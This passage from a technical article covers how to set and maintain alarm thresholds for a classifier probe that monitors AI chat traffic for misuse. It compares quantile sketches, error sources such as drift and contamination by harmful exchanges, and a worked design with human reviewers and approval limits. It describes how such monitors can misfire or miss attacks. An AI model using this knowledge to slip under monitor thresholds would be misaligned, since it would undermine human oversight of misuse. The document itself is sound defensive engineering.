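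For the 99.9% quantile, Greenwald–Khanna returned the maximum of the data, which an additive error limit permits. An alarm threshold set there would have produced no alarms on that data. Greenwald–Khanna also used an average of 18 MB per summary, compared with 8 kB for the t-digest. This is a vendor's benchmark of functions in its own database, but the ranking matches what the theory of additive and relative errors would predict.

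Shi advises using a sketch that limits rank error for estimating how many items cross a threshold, and recommends Greenwald–Khanna and KLL for finding the top 1%. The general advice suits alarm thresholds, but the benchmark shows that the recommendation of those two sketches fails at 0.1%. ReqSketch is the better choice among sketches that limit rank error. The bfloat16 histogram did surprisingly well and would suit logits too. Near a logit of 6, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.03 apart, so rounding would change the false-alarm rate by at most about 3%. Rounding probabilities to bfloat16 would produce the ties described earlier.

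The talk also argues that exact calculation doesn't work at the scale of the 7.32 billion rows, where one exact quantile took 15 seconds and 39 GiB of memory. The deployment would need ten years to produce that many exchange scores.

None of these benchmarks goes beyond the 99.9% quantile. Apache DataSketches' *ReqSketch* recommends the sketch even for the 99.999% quantile, because its error shrinks to zero towards the maximum. But the accuracy tests in the library's documentation use 100 evenly spaced ranks, and the highest rank below the maximum is about 99%.

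### Which error dominates

Even a perfect algorithm would leave three sources of error: too few scores, drift, and harmful exchanges among the calibration data. The next table compares their effects on the false-alarm rate, relative to the target, for a threshold calculated from a day of traffic. It assumes that benign scores rise steadily by 0.1 logits a day. Harmful exchanges make up 0.02% of traffic, and their scores are distributed as in the earlier surge example.

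| Source of error | 5% target | 0.1% target | 0.001% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few scores (one standard deviation) | ±0.3% | ±2.2% | ±22% |
| Approximation by ReqSketch (limit) | ±5% | ±5% | ±5% |
| Approximation by KLL (limit) | ±20% | ±1,000% | ±100,000% |
| Steady drift | +5% | +5% | +5% |
| Harmful exchanges in the data | −0.4% | −16% | −62% |

(A false-alarm rate cannot fall by more than 100%, so KLL's lower limit at the two stricter targets is simply zero.)

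At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, drift is the largest error left after exact sorting. A slightly inaccurate sketch could double that error, but it would be tolerable either way. At 0.1%, harmful exchanges are the largest source of error unless the operator has chosen an additive-error sketch. Together with drift, they would bring the false-alarm rate to about 0.088%, and replacing ReqSketch with exact sorting would barely change that.

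At the 0.001% target, the threshold should allow only 20 false alarms a day, while the traffic contains 400 harmful exchanges. A threshold that allows 20 alarms in total would produce about 8 false alarms and catch 3% of the harmful exchanges. If the operator could remove all harmful scores from the calibration data, the monitor would catch about 8%. Chance variation is also a serious problem, because one day gives only 20 exceedances. The choice between sorting and ReqSketch is almost irrelevant here, because a ReqSketch with a 5% limit has to keep the top 20 scores exactly.

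Sudden changes can cause far larger errors than anything in the table except KLL's limits. A rise of 1 logit increases the false-alarm rate by 172% at all three targets until the threshold catches up. Calibration data from a different source can also cause a large error. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated on WildChat had refusal rates 27% and 62% below target in production.

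### When almost any method will do

At the 5.5% escalation rate of the same researchers' production probe, a KLL sketch with a 1% rank error could lead to anywhere from 90,000 to 130,000 escalations a day instead of 110,000. No customer would notice, because an escalation only triggers another classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. If the second classifier accounted for all of that compute, 18% more escalations would raise the figure to 4.1%.

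At this depth, a single server collects 2,200 exceedances a day, enough to set its own threshold to within about 2%. The constant-step rule also works much better than at 0.1%. With steps of 0.001 logits, it has a jitter of 2% and a memory of only 13 minutes. An operator can therefore use whichever method the existing metrics system provides, as long as the threshold doesn't drift so high that attacks no longer reach the second stage.

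### A worked design

If alarms in the deployment send exchanges to human reviewers and the company is allowed to keep scores for several days, exact sorting is the best choice. When an exchange ends, its server sends the highest logit to a central log as a 32-bit number, along with the time, account, model version and number of tokens scored. At 30 bytes per record, the log grows by 60 MB a day. Every ten minutes, a program sorts the latest 24 hours of scores and updates the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm only on scores strictly above the threshold.

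A 24-hour window covers the whole daily cycle, and reviewers' capacity is also measured per day. The false-alarm rate will vary over the day, which is tolerable for a review queue. A five-hour window would have about twice the sampling error, and its threshold would still be wrong every morning.

Before each calculation, the program removes misuse that reviewers have confirmed and limits every account to 20 exceedances a day. When 0.02% of traffic is harmful, removing confirmed misuse lowers the threshold by about 0.17 logits and results in about 2,330 alarms a day, enough work for 25 reviewers. An operator with only 21 reviewers could leave the confirmed cases in and accept a total alarm rate of 0.1%, but would catch slightly less misuse.

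The threshold may move up to 0.3 logits from the last value a person approved. A second counter records how many scores exceed a fixed reference, initially equal to the approved threshold. If benign scores suddenly increase by 1 logit, this count rises from 83 to about 226 an hour, and someone can investigate within the first hour. The 24-hour threshold would take about five hours to reach its 0.3-logit limit.

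The log is most useful at this point, because the operator can choose a new window after the change. Two hours after the change, reviewers have received about 260 extra alarms, and the log holds about 167,000 new exchanges, enough to set the threshold to within about 8% without using any old scores. Hourly sketches would also work, but only if the change happened close to the start of an hour. Before approving the new threshold, someone should check a sample of the extra alarms and run the stored attacks. A model update needs the same checks and a fresh log, filled from a small share of traffic before the new version reaches everyone.

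If the company has promised not to keep individual scores, each server can send an hourly histogram of logits instead. Bins 0.02 logits wide would change the false-alarm rate by at most 2%, and 24 merged histograms take less than 200 kB. ReqSketch is preferable when nobody can predict the range of scores, for example because the probe changes often. A t-digest that already runs in the company's metrics system would be acceptable if its scale function keeps the end clusters small and someone regularly compares its threshold with an exact one. The comparison is needed because, according to Apache DataSketches, there is no mathematical basis for estimating the t-digest's error.

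The choice of method would change more if alarms blocked responses. The constant-step rule would then be better than sorting, because blocked exchanges have incomplete maxima. It can run within the same 0.3-logit band, with the fixed reference no higher than the live threshold.

If each of the 2,000 customers had a separate threshold, data would be the main constraint. *MagnifierSketch* (Guo, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sketch that tracks one preset quantile for each of many sources, such as customers. It saves memory by filtering out sources with few values and assumes that the distribution stays stable. But small customers also need a threshold, so a separate reference for each customer plus one common offset is more practical.

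A target of 0.001% would need 20 days of traffic to collect 400 exceedances. At the assumed drift of 0.1 logits a day, the threshold would then lag by 1 logit. Shortening the window to two days would cut the lag to 0.1 logits but leave only 40 exceedances. Fitting a curve to the scores above a lower threshold could make better use of those two days of traffic, if the tail had a single shape.
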